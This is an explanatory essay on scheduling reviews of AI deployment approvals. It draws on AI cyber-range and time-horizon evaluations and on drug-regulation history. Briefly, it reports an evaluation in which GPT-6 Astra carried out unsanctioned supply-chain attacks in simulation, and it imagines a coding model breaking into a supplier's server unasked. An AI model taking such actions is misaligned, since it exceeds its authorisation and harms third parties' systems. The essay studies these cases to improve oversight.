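# Scheduled revision of AI risk assessments and deployment approvals

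## Why AI approvals go out of date and what makes one revisable

A deployment approval is a decision by a company or regulator that an AI system may go into use or stay in use. It rests on a risk assessment, a documented judgement of what harm the system could do and how likely that harm is. The tests behind that judgement are run over a few weeks, but the approval lasts as long as the system stays in service unless someone has arranged a review. Drug regulators, legislatures and writers of clinical guidelines have faced the same problem for decades. They have tried requiring further evidence after approval, starting with a few users, fixing review dates, writing laws that lapse unless renewed, holding reviews after accidents, and using powers to withdraw products. AI companies and governments now borrow these methods, in a field where evidence can become outdated within months.

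Two tests from 2026 give an idea of the pace. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to take over. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, in three of ten attempts. AISI concluded only that the model could attack poorly defended networks once given access. Its ability against well-defended networks remained unknown.

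AISI then built a series of harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to make and has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route in. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models took over the network in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more starting access than AISI had intended. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports 11 completed runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra, with a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

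The April report's findings about that version of Mythos Preview, on that network, still stand. But anyone who read the report in April and planned on the assumption that AI models could not compromise hardened networks had less than eight months before that assumption failed.

### How the basis of an approval decays

Sometimes the system itself changes because developers keep training a model after its first assessment, often under the same name. AISI later tested a newer checkpoint (a saved version) of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, and The Decoder reported that it finished the attack in six of ten attempts, compared with three for the earlier one. With only ten runs per version, chance alone could produce that gap. But the newer checkpoint also completed AISI's second range, which the version tested in April had never done. Anthropic's partners received the newer checkpoint, so an approval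 that cited only the April figures would have described a weaker model than the one in use.

Safeguards are part of the system too. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of cyber-related jailbreak attempts (prompts written to get past a model's refusals), against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to SecurityWeek. An approval based on the higher figure is out of date if the company later loosens a filter to please legitimate customers, even if the model itself hasn't changed.

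The world around a model can also change while the model stays the same. Users connect it to new tools, attackers trade prompts that work, and computing gets cheaper. Cheaper computing matters because it allows longer runs. AISI capped its April runs at 100 million tokens (the word fragments models read and write), and Mythos Preview was still making progress at the cap. An attacker with a bigger budget should therefore expect to get more out of the same model than AISI did.

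A decision about one model can also go out of date because rival models improve. In 2025 AISI estimated from internal evaluations that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were 6 to 10 months behind the most capable models. It found a narrower gap in later tests of cyber ability, but cautioned that this did not predict whether open-weight models would match the more recent jumps in capability. A narrower gap can weaken the case for an approval or for a restriction. If a company approved a model because it expected defenders to have most of a year to patch their systems before attackers got the same ability without safeguards, that reasoning is now weaker. If it restricted a model because nothing comparable was freely available, the restriction may now protect less than it did.

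The best-known gauge of how fast the frontier moves comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, in the time a human expert would need, at which a model will probably succeed half the time. For most tasks METR pays skilled professionals to do the work against the clock. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the successes and failures. With task length on a logarithmic scale, the curve can be written as

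$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the human time a task takes, $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the horizon, since $p=1/2$ when $t=h$. The horizon measures difficulty, then, and not how long a model can work alone: on tasks they complete, AI agents are typically several times faster than people.

When Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the horizon of the best models was doubling about every seven months. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The horizon grows by a factor of $2^{12/7}\approx 3.3$ in a year at the first rate and $2^{12/3.6}\approx 10$ at the second. AISI also shortened its estimate of the doubling time for cyber tasks,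 from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. Newer models then exceeded that rate too, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

The tasks behind these numbers come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are tidier than real work. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human completion times included. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could still be biased if stronger people attempted the harder tasks, which the available data did not allow the analysis to test. Doublings may also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation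 and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold jumps. For someone choosing how often to review an approval, the doubling time looks more dependable than the horizons themselves. It describes progress from one best model to the next, so the doubling in ability between January and May comes from the competitors and successors of a model approved in January, not from that model itself.

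The last reason approvals go out of date is that people learn more about a system that has not changed. On 28 September 2026, AISI published an evaluation in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. (A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people's systems depend on.) The evaluation did not change the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that fix its behaviour, but it weakened the case for trusting the model with other people's code.

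Measurement errors also come to light over time. In March 2026 METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had affected its published time horizons, and ErnestScribbler calculated that counting the failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, would raise horizons by 28–47%. Other information arrives late or not at all, because a METR evaluation takes at least one to two weeks and METR skips some models for lack of staff time. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. By November it had harder tasks, on which public models reached up to 27 hours, so for a while companies had been deploying models that the standard test could not properly measure.

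### The parts of a revisable approval

To keep up with these changes, an approval needs more than a promise to review it later. Suppose a company approves a coding model in January for customers who will let it work inside their networks. According to the risk assessment, the model cannot break into a hardened network unaided while its safeguards are on. In April, with a review due in July, a customer reports that the model has got into a supplier's server without being asked to.

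The April report reopens the approval only if somebody defined a *trigger* in January, which is an event that forces a review before the scheduled one. The trigger could be "any unauthorised access to a third party's system". Without a trigger, the report is filed and the model keeps running in every customer's network for three more months.

July is the *review date*, fixed in advance, on which the approving body must reconsider its decision whether or not anything has happened. This date is useful even when a trigger exists, because the customer might not notice the break-in, or might notice and not report it. Computing also gets cheaper and attackers more skilled gradually, with no single event to report. In these cases, without a review date, the January decision would stand indefinitely.

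An *evidence duty* requires the approved party to produce specified evidence by a specified date. For example, the company might have to rerun its break-in tests in June, on the version then in service and with the best attack tools then available. Without this duty, the reviewers in July would have only the January tests and one customer's account of an incident. They could not tell whether such incidents were rare or common, and the company would have little reason to pay for tests that could lead to it losing a product.

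A *decision standard* states in advance which results would justify continuing, narrowing or ending the approval. Suppose the model breaks in twice in twenty runs during the June tests. If nobody wrote a standard beforehand, the reviewers must set the limit on break-ins in July, when the model has paying customers and everyone can see which decision each possible limit would produce.

The *default rule* determines what happens to the approval if the review is late, inconclusive or never held. If the company asks for another two months to rerun the tests, for example, the rule might suspend the model's network access until the results are in, or let the model keep working as before. When no rule is written down, the model nearly always keeps working, because a product already in use stays in use until someone acts, and the company then loses nothing by delaying the review.

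Finally, somebody must hold the *power of withdrawal*, the legal authority and technical means to end or narrow the approval. If the July review finds the model unsafe and no one can make the company or its customers switch it off, the finding is only advice. A body that can only ban the model outright may also hesitate to act in cases where it would have removed the model's network access if it could.

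Scholars of regulation use the term "planned adaptation" for committing in advance to a re-evaluation and systematically gathering evidence for it. The concept covers the review date and the evidence duty well. The other four parts are easier to leave out, and the default rule is perhaps the easiest, because its absence isn't noticeable until a deadline passes.

### How a drug differs from an AI model

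Medicines supply much of the experience with such arrangements, and the comparison with AI has limits. A drug's molecule stays fixed. The tablet that a patient swallows in December is chemically the one that went through the trial, whereas a developer can alter a model, its instructions or its safeguards overnight. (A fixed molecule does not guarantee a fixed effect: an antibiotic loses its power as bacteria grow resistant, much as a model's safeguards wear thin once attackers have studied them.)

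Researchers can also test a drug's effects in trials, by giving it to some patients and not to others and counting outcomes. No one can use such a trial to measure how likely a model is to help a criminal bring down a power grid, because the event is rare, it depends on what a determined person attempts, and an experimenter could not let it happen. Evaluators use simulated networks instead, but AISI acknowledged in April that its own had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

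Regulators can stop the supply of a drug, but whether an AI model can be withdrawn depends on how it reaches its users. A company that runs a model on its own computers can cut off access faster than pharmacies can remove a drug from their shelves. If the company has published the model's weights, however, it cannot recall copies that others have downloaded.

AI systems are quicker to retest than drugs. A drug trial can take years, while GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours, as Constantin reports, so an evaluator can repeat such a test on every new version at modest cost. Building a test hard enough to be informative takes more work. Zero Energy took five months, and the models solved it on first use.

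### Who grants approvals now

Developers approve most frontier models themselves. Regulators decide on some AI products in their fields, such as software in medical devices, but a general-purpose model usually reaches the public when its developer judges it ready. The large developers make that judgement under frontier safety frameworks, which are their own published rules for assessing and limiting severe risks.

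Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that the model had reached this threshold. SecurityWeek noted that the classification required additional safeguards before release. The framework therefore had real consequences, but OpenAI wrote the threshold, judged the model against it and decided which safeguards were enough. A company with that much control can also move any review date it sets for itself.

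Outside testers provide a limited check. Constantin reports that AISI had four days to test GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, before its release. AISI later said that its results supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating, but the public could not read those results until 1 December, when the model had been on the market for about two weeks.

In the United States, a presidential order of June 2026 invited developers to give national security agencies early access to their most cyber-capable models. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the arrangement is voluntary and gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch. Proposals to license frontier models would give a regulator that authority. The White House finished its framework for the voluntary tests in August but still had not published it in September, according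 to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore could not check whether the framework provided for review after launch.

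## Early approval with a duty to produce later evidence

Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has let companies sell some drugs before any trial has shown that patients live longer or feel better, provided that the companies test this in a trial afterwards. This route, known as accelerated approval, is probably any regulator's longest-running test of a duty to produce evidence after approval. The FDA used it 278 times up to the end of 2021, so there is a long record of whether companies ran the required trials.

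### From surrogate endpoint to confirmed benefit

To qualify, a drug must treat a serious or life-threatening condition. The company usually tests it against a surrogate endpoint, a measure such as tumour shrinkage that stands in for patients feeling better or living longer. By law, the effect on the surrogate must be "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit", according to the FDA's *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025). *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025), a review by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), reports that neither Congress nor the FDA has defined how likely that must be.

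Some surrogates are much better than others. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) gives cholesterol as a good example. Years of research have tied lower LDL cholesterol to fewer heart attacks, so the FDA accepts it for ordinary approval, with no further trial. Accelerated approval is for surrogates without that backing. These are risky because a measure can track a disease without influencing it. For example, sicker patients may have more of some protein in their blood, but a drug that clears the protein may leave them just as sick.

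The early trials are also short and small. *Comparison of Duration of Postapproval vs Pivotal Trials for Therapeutic Agents* (Wallach, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2021) found that, for 32 uses approved between 2009 and 2018, the trials behind the approval lasted a median of 10 months and enrolled a median of 164 patients, compared with a median of 520 patients in the later trials.

When the FDA approves the drug, its letter sets out the confirmatory trial the company must run and the dates for each stage. The company can start selling at once. If the trial shows a benefit, the FDA converts the approval to a traditional one. If the trial fails or stalls, the FDA can ask the company to withdraw the drug, and can start formal proceedings if the company refuses. Each approval covers one *indication*, the use of the drug for a particular disease, so a cancer drug can lose one use and keep the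 rest.

The pathway therefore requires companies to produce later evidence and allows the regulator to withdraw approval, but its default favours the company. An accelerated approval has no expiry date, so a drug whose trial is years late stays on sale until someone withdraws it.

### What the bargain buys

The FDA created the accelerated approval pathway in response to the AIDS epidemic, when patients were dying while new drugs went through trials to prove a clinical benefit. Infectious diseases accounted for 65% of these approvals in the first ten years, but between 2012 and 2021, 83% were for cancers.

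Patients who take these drugs accept that some will turn out not to work. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) estimated the survival gains for people on Medicare, the US insurance programme for older adults, by combining estimates of how many received cancer drugs during the period of early access with survival results from the trials. About 179,000 people received drugs for 90 indications approved between 2012 and 2020, and gained an estimated 76,164 years of life. Three approvals, one for melanoma and two for lung cancer, accounted for 68% of that gain. More than half of the patients took drugs for indications with no demonstrated survival benefit, and 17% took drugs for indications that were later withdrawn from the market.

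Most of the survival gains thus came from a few drugs, while many others did little or nothing for survival. Medicare spent an extra $20.1 billion on early access, or about $263,000 per year of life gained. Whether that spending is worthwhile depends largely on how quickly confirmatory trials distinguish the successful drugs from the rest.

### How often companies deliver

The most favourable account of the record comes from staff at Amgen, a drug company that uses the pathway. Beakes-Read, Neisser and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021*, counted 139 conversions out of 278 approvals, exactly half, with a median time to conversion of 3.2 years. Their figures by decade show how much was still undecided:

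| Year of approval | Approvals | Converted | Withdrawn | Still waiting at end of 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992–2001 | 52 | 44 | 6 | 2 |
| 2002–2011 | 59 | 44 | 12 | 3 |
| 2012–2021 | 167 | 51 | 14 | 102 |

The median of 3.2 years covers only the drugs that converted, so it excludes drugs still waiting, however long they have waited. Of the 107 approvals still waiting, 30 had been on the market for more than 3.2 years. Beakes-Read and colleagues classed 22 of those 30 as on time, but 12 of the 22 were on time only because the FDA had agreed to move the dates.

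The record looks worse when measured against the original dates. In 2022 the HHS inspector general's *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* found that 35 of the 104 drug applications with unfinished trials had missed at least one of those dates. Four were between five and nearly twelve years late. It also found that Medicare and Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, had spent more than $18 billion in four years on the drugs in those 35 applications.

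The ratio of 35 out of 104 understates how often trials run late, because many of the 104 had deadlines that hadn't arrived yet, and trials that had finished late were left out. *Timing of Confirmatory Trials for Drugs Granted Accelerated Approval* (Deshmukh, Kesselheim and Rome, 2023) covers only trials that companies had completed or that had fallen due, and 54 of those 100 were late. Thirty of the 54 eventually met the requirement, typically a year late, which is tolerable. The other 24 were still unfinished, a median of 1.8 years past the deadline.

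### Why trials slip

Approval makes a confirmatory trial harder to run, because a patient who can get the drug from a doctor has little reason to join a study that might assign them a placebo. For example, the lymphoma drug Folotyn was approved in 2009 and went on sale before its confirmatory trials had started. Enrolment became harder as doctors made the drug part of normal care. The company had also failed to settle on a dose for use in combination with other drugs, and another manufacturer took over the product in 2019. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that the current trial will finish in 2030, 21 years after approval.

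Delay is also profitable, because the drug earns money throughout the wait and the finished trial may show that the drug doesn't work. Deshmukh and colleagues note that manufacturers face few consequences for being late. The manufacturers Kaltenboeck and colleagues interviewed acknowledged the incentive but said most companies act in good faith.

Some delays aren't the companies' fault. Beakes-Read and colleagues attribute three of the 12 revised timetables to the pandemic. In four cancer trials, patients' disease got worse more slowly than expected, so researchers had to wait longer for enough data. The money can't be the whole explanation either, since companies with cancer drugs have it too, and 46% of their trials were late, compared with 15 of 16 trials for other diseases. But the sample for other diseases is small, and 14 of those 16 trials were for blood disorders.

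### Aduhelm and Exondys 51

Biogen ran two identical trials to test whether its Alzheimer's drug, Aduhelm (aducanumab), slowed cognitive decline. It stopped both when an interim analysis suggested that they would fail, but later data showed that one had succeeded and the other had not. Biogen took the conflicting results to the FDA and worked on them with the agency. The FDA's file lists five meetings between July 2019 and July 2020, but congressional investigators counted at least 40.

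The FDA then put the evidence to a committee of outside experts. Ten of its 11 members voted that the successful trial could not serve as primary evidence that the drug worked, and the eleventh was uncertain. Traditional approval now looked unlikely, so the FDA turned to a surrogate measure, the drug's ability to clear amyloid plaques from the brain. The agency's statistical reviewer objected that the trials had been designed to test cognition, not plaques, while other reviewers wanted to grant traditional approval. In June 2021, the agency's leaders chose accelerated approval without having asked the committee about that option, and three committee members resigned.

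Biogen priced Aduhelm at $56,000 a year and had about nine years to complete the confirmatory trial. In October 2022 the trial was still recruiting patients, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2022). By then Medicare was paying for the drug only for patients in certain clinical trials. Its refusal to pay for other patients put more pressure on Biogen than anything the FDA did. In 2024 Biogen stopped selling Aduhelm and ended the confirmatory trial early, so it never produced the required evidence.

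The plaque surrogate has some value. Lecanemab, which Biogen helped to develop, won accelerated approval on the same surrogate in January 2023, and a confirmatory trial verified its benefit within the year. However, Kaltenboeck and colleagues count eight plaque-clearing antibodies that reached late-stage trials and see signs of slower decline in only two, lecanemab and donanemab. (They give Aduhelm no credit for its one successful trial.) A surrogate with that record can justify a trial, but patients can learn very little from it about any particular drug.

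The surrogate evidence for Exondys 51 (eteplirsen) was weaker. Sarepta Therapeutics developed the drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal disease in which boys lack dystrophin, a protein that muscles need. The drug makes cells skip a faulty stretch of the gene so that they produce a shortened dystrophin. Sarepta first sought accelerated approval based on improved mobility, but FDA reviewers found those data unreliable and pointed the company towards dystrophin levels instead. Key staff thought a level of about 10% of normal would be reasonably likely to predict a benefit, but the trials showed less than 1%.

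The review team recommended rejection, and an advisory committee voted 8 to 6 that Sarepta had not provided substantial evidence. Three of the six members who sided with the company represented patients or consumers. The director of the FDA's drug centre decided to approve the drug anyway, arguing that the disease was fatal, that no other treatment existed, and that Sarepta would run out of money for research if the FDA refused. A senior official formally disputed the decision, but the FDA Commissioner upheld the approval in 2016.

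Sarepta's confirmatory trial was due in 2021, but by January 2025 it had still produced no evidence that the drug worked. Meanwhile, the approval had become a precedent. Between 2019 and 2021, the FDA granted accelerated approval to three more Duchenne drugs, two of them Sarepta's, based on similar effects on the same surrogate endpoint. One reviewer doubted that the effect met the legal standard but felt bound by the earlier decisions. In November 2025, Sarepta published confirmatory results for two of its later drugs. After 96 weeks, the difference in stair climbing between patients on the drugs and patients on placebo was not statistically significant. Sarepta said it would still seek full approval.

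HHS OIG reviewed 24 accelerated approvals and had concerns of this kind about these two and a third, Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth. It picked ten of the 24 because people it interviewed considered them troubling, so three in 24 is not an estimate of how common such cases are.

### The 2022 reform

In December 2022 Congress passed the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act (FDORA) to address late confirmatory trials. Crowell & Moring's *New Draft Guidance From FDA* recounts that some companies had not finalised a trial plan or enrolled a single patient more than a year after approval. The FDA may now require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it approves the drug. FDA Law Blog's *When is a confirmatory trial underway* (2025) explains that the agency can also set enrolment targets and completion dates, and that a company that fails to pursue them with "due diligence" risks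 losing the approval. Companies must report progress about every 180 days instead of once a year, and Al-Faruque's *Accelerated approval* (2024) adds that the FDA must publish the reports. The act also gave the agency a faster procedure for removing drugs from the market.

In January 2025 the FDA explained when it would consider a confirmatory trial to be under way. The trial must have a realistic completion date, the company's progress and plans must make timely completion likely, and at least some patients must have enrolled. If the FDA expects recruitment to collapse once the drug is on the market, it may require full enrolment before approval. It may waive the requirement to have a trial under way for some rare diseases, or when the trial has to wait for an outbreak.

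The National Center for Health Research's *Public Comment Regarding Accelerated Approval* (2025) criticises these criteria as vague. BioSpace's *When Are Confirmatory Trials ‘Underway’* reports a similar, earlier complaint from industry. After the FDA turned down Regeneron's antibody odronextamab in March 2024 over enrolment in its confirmatory trials, a company executive asked what "well underway" was supposed to mean. The FDA still listed the guidance as a draft in May 2026.

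The rule can make patients wait for a promising drug because its maker has not started a trial. Richard Pazdur, as head of the FDA's cancer centre, said he would refuse accelerated approval without a trial under way, even for a drug that looked safe and effective, according to Pink Sheet's *Accelerated Approval*. Small companies may also need the approval to pay for the trial. Stealth BioTherapeutics planned to fund its study of Forzinity, a drug for a disease with fewer than 150 living US patients, by selling a voucher that came with the approval. The FDA approved the drug in September 2025 and let enrolment begin in early 2026.

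It is not yet known whether the reform has made companies more likely to finish trials on time. They get a median of 3.5 years, so the trials attached to the first approvals under the new law began falling due only around the middle of 2026. The FDA seems to have become firmer. It withdrew six cancer indications between 1999 and 2021 and has withdrawn another 25 since then, mostly by asking the company to withdraw them, but these later withdrawals began before Congress acted.

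Kaltenboeck and colleagues also cite an analysis in which the average time to full approval for cancer drugs fell from 4.3 years for 1992–2013 to 2.3 years for 2014–2024. At least part of that fall may be an artifact of the 2024 cutoff. A drug given accelerated approval in 2022 is counted only if it converted to full approval within two years, so slower conversions are missing. AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) reports that, among older cancer approvals with at least five years of follow-up, the time to conversion rose from 1.6 to 3.6 years, while the time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 to 3.6 years.

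The HHS inspector general also recommended that the FDA define when its new council on accelerated approval must advise on a difficult application, to help prevent another approval like Aduhelm's. The FDA declined, and the inspector general closed the recommendation as unimplemented in May 2026.

### What conversion proves

Critics object that the FDA often converts approvals on the strength of another surrogate, so the success rates so far, which count conversions, may not show how many drugs help patients. *Clinical benefit and regulatory outcomes of cancer drugs receiving accelerated approval* (Liu and colleagues, 2024) followed for more than five years 46 cancer indications approved between 2013 and 2017. Confirmatory trials showed longer survival or better quality of life for 43% of them and no such improvement for 41%. The remaining 15% had no results yet. In a slightly larger group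 of 48 conversions, 29 relied on surrogate measures.

A trial that shows no survival benefit doesn't prove that there is none, which gives drug companies a partial defence. In many cancer trials, patients in the comparison group switch to the new drug once their disease worsens, which is humane but narrows any difference in survival. Other trials are too small to detect a modest gain. This defence is weaker for quality of life, which researchers can measure before anyone switches. And some drugs that delayed tumour growth have turned out to shorten lives, usually because they were toxic or the early effect was small.

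Elevidys, Sarepta's gene therapy for Duchenne, is an even clearer case. Its confirmatory trial missed its main goal, because treated boys improved by 2.6 points on a 34-point movement scale and boys on placebo improved by 1.9, a difference that could be due to chance. The FDA still granted full approval for boys who could still walk, citing improvements on secondary measures that the trial had not been designed to test. Several patients later died of liver failure. The 50% conversion rate is therefore best read as the share of approvals where the later evidence satisfied the FDA. The share with proven benefit to patients is lower, at least among cancer drugs.

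### The European version

The European Union's equivalent is the conditional marketing authorisation. Under a 2006 regulation it lasts for one year, and the company must apply to renew it at least six months before it expires. In each application the company reports on the studies it promised to complete, called "specific obligations", and the European Medicines Agency reassesses the drug's benefits and risks. Unlike the American pathway, this one has an annual review date, and the authorisation lapses if the company does not apply for renewal. But once a company has applied, the authorisation stays valid until the European Commission decides, so the drug stays on sale during a long dispute.

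In a 2017 report on the scheme's first ten years, the European Medicines Agency counted 30 conditional authorisations. Eleven had become standard authorisations, after four years on average, and 17 were still conditional. Companies had withdrawn the other two for commercial reasons. Despite yearly reviews, the authorities had not revoked or suspended any.

Translarna, another Duchenne drug, shows what the yearly review can involve. The EU authorised it conditionally in 2014. A confirmatory trial missed its main goal in 2015, but the authorities kept renewing the authorisation while the company ran another trial. The agency's experts recommended against renewal in September 2023, and the Commission let the authorisation end in March 2025. Europe was stricter about initial approval. The agency's experts advised against Exondys 51 and Aduhelm, and neither reached the EU market.

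### A confirmatory study for an AI model

Most of the evidence behind an AI deployment approval is surrogate evidence. Benchmark scores and red-team exercises, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, substitute for evidence of what will happen when millions of people use it. The FDA's question applies directly: does a change in the test result predict a change in the outcome? For example, GPT-6 Astra's higher refusal rate on jailbreak attempts is a large improvement in the surrogate, but actual misuse might fall by much less if attackers keep trying until something works.

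A confirmatory study would count events in real use. For a coding model that works inside customers' networks, the outcome could be unauthorised access to someone else's system, per million tasks, as judged by investigators who do not work for the developer. Suppose that each task carries an independent probability $p$ of such an event and that nobody observes one in $n$ tasks. The largest $p$ still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, solves

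$$(1-p)^n = 0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

Showing that the rate is below one in a million therefore takes about three million tasks with no detected event. If monitoring catches only a tenth of the events, it takes thirty million. Few drug trials could reach such numbers, but a popular model may do so quickly, because its use after release supplies the study with data. Putting a drug on sale, by contrast, makes it harder to recruit patients for a trial.

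The comparison group is harder to keep. Once every customer has the new model, no one can tell whether a rise in incidents comes from the model or from more determined attackers. The developer would have to arrange before launch to keep a randomly chosen group of customers on the old version. No such trial can measure the gravest harms, so for those the study would again have to rely on surrogates, in this case near misses and blocked attempts.

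The other difficulty is that an AI model may be replaced within months. A result after three years is still useful for a drug, which can stay on the market for decades, but an AI developer could answer every late study by pointing out that the model has been retired. The duty to produce evidence would therefore have to carry over to the successor model, particularly if the developer had cited the old model's record to justify releasing the new one, as happened with the drugs that followed Exondys 51.

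No frontier developer appears to have tied a model's release to a study of this kind, with a fixed question, a completion date and a result that would end the approval. The closest law is the EU's AI Act of 2024, which requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions, to collect and analyse data on how the systems perform throughout their lifetimes. A provider could meet that duty for years without testing whether its original risk assessment was right.

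## Starting with few users and widening access in stages

Once the FDA grants accelerated approval, doctors can prescribe the drug to anyone with the approved condition while the confirmatory trial is still recruiting. If the early evidence was misleading, all of those patients have taken an ineffective or harmful drug. A regulator can limit the damage by letting a small group use a product first and widening access as results come in. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) began trying to plan drug development this way in 2014, and California now does it for driverless cars. AI companies do it less formally with some of their models.

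### Adaptive pathways

EMA called its version adaptive pathways. As EMA's *Adaptive pathways* describes it, a drug is first authorised for a small group of patients likely to benefit most. The company then collects more evidence, which the agency uses to widen or narrow the authorised use. RAPS's *EMA Spells Out New Expectations* reports that Pluristem Therapeutics, for example, planned to develop a cell therapy for one subgroup of people with critical limb ischaemia, a severe loss of blood flow to the limbs, before moving on to others.

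Before the drug goes on sale, the company settles the plan for the later evidence in talks with the regulator, patients and health technology assessment (HTA) bodies, which advise health services on whether a drug is worth paying for. If European health services decline to pay for a drug approved on limited evidence, the approval helps few of their patients.

Adaptive pathways relied on legal tools EMA already had, chiefly the conditional marketing authorisation with its yearly renewal, rather than a new kind of approval. A drug's benefits still had to outweigh its risks in the group that would take it. *The Iterative Development of Medicines* (Nicotera, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2019) recounts that the agency first called the approach "adaptive licensing" and changed the name to put the focus on how companies develop drugs. *Adaptive pathways*, EMA's June 2016 reply to nine scientists, confirmed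 that the evidence plan became legally binding once a drug was authorised, but only on the company. HTA bodies that had helped to write a plan were therefore free to disregard its results.

### The pilot of 2014 to 2016

EMA opened its adaptive pathways pilot in March 2014 to companies with drugs already in development. Brennan (2016), in *EMA to Continue Adaptive Pathways Program as Pilot Ends*, lists the entry criteria from the agency's final report. A company had to gather evidence in steps, either by starting with the neediest patients and expanding, or by starting with a conditional authorisation and reducing the uncertainty afterwards. It also had to involve HTA bodies, propose how to meet their demands, and supplement its randomised trials with real-world data (data from ordinary care, such as patient registries).

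Companies submitted 62 applications. EMA accepted 20 for a short first meeting and 18 for a longer one with HTA bodies and other outside parties. Patient representatives attended only four of the longer meetings. Seven proposals went on to formal advice, six from EMA and HTA bodies together and one from EMA alone. The agency told most applicants to develop their drugs in the usual way. According to Nicotera and colleagues, many had applied too late, because the talks were supposed to start before phase II, the mid-stage trials that give the first real indication of whether a drug works.

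The pilot ended in August 2016, after its seven front-runners had received advice on their plans. It could show whether companies, regulators and health technology assessment (HTA) bodies were able to agree on a plan, but not whether widening access in stages protects patients.

The results were poor even on the narrower question. EMA wrote in its final report that most of the companies' plans for real-world data were "vague" and lacked a critical discussion of the data's quality and potential for bias. Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG), itself an HTA body, took up that admission in *Adaptive pathways* (2016). The paper argued that neither the industry nor EMA knew how to draw reliable conclusions about benefit and harm from such data, and that EMA had offered no proposals of its own. IQWiG wanted the agency to rethink the concept before accepting more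 drugs.

The objection is serious, because patients are supposed to get the later evidence in exchange for an earlier approval. In ordinary care, doctors choose who gets a new drug, so if those patients do better than others, they may have been healthier to begin with.

Prescrire's *EMA's report on adaptive pathways* (2016), a joint statement by the Nordic Cochrane Centre, the Medicines in Europe Forum and the International Society of Drug Bulletins, called the pilot a failure. The three groups feared that drugs would reach the market on surrogate endpoints from mid-stage trials, a weaker standard than usual. They noted that, by EMA's own account, some of the seven proposals had stalled because later advice cast doubt on whether the plans were feasible and sound. They and IQWiG also objected to the secrecy. EMA had promised companies a confidential "safe harbour" for early talks, so its report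 left out the diseases and the trial designs.

EMA replied to IQWiG that the pilot had been "intended to be a learning exercise" about real-world data, according to BioCentury's *EMA responds to IQWiG criticism of adaptive pathway* (2016). Pink Sheet's *EMA Defends Adaptive Pathways Against Fresh Attack Following Pilot Report* recounts that EMA also dismissed the call to stop taking applications. EMA had already told the nine scientists that every drug would face the usual test of benefits against risks. The legal test is the same, but a drug can pass it on less evidence when its patients have no alternative, which was the critics' concern.

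The nine scientists had also warned that once a drug is on the market, demand may persist even if the drug turns out to be less effective or more harmful than doctors first believed. EMA acknowledged that doctors had not always acted on warnings and restrictions, but cited recent cases in which well-managed restrictions had worked. Nicotera and colleagues add that some European countries lack reliable ways to limit prescriptions to the authorised group. In those countries, a small first stage can grow into a large one without anyone deciding to expand it.

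### What became of the approach

In December 2016 EMA held a workshop on the pilot. EMA reported that participants broadly agreed that the approach would suit only a limited number of drugs and needed "exit strategies" for stopping a drug's use when confirmatory data did not arrive. After the pilot ended, companies could still raise adaptive pathways in joint advice sessions with HTA bodies. In July 2026 EMA still described itself on its website as "exploring" the concept.

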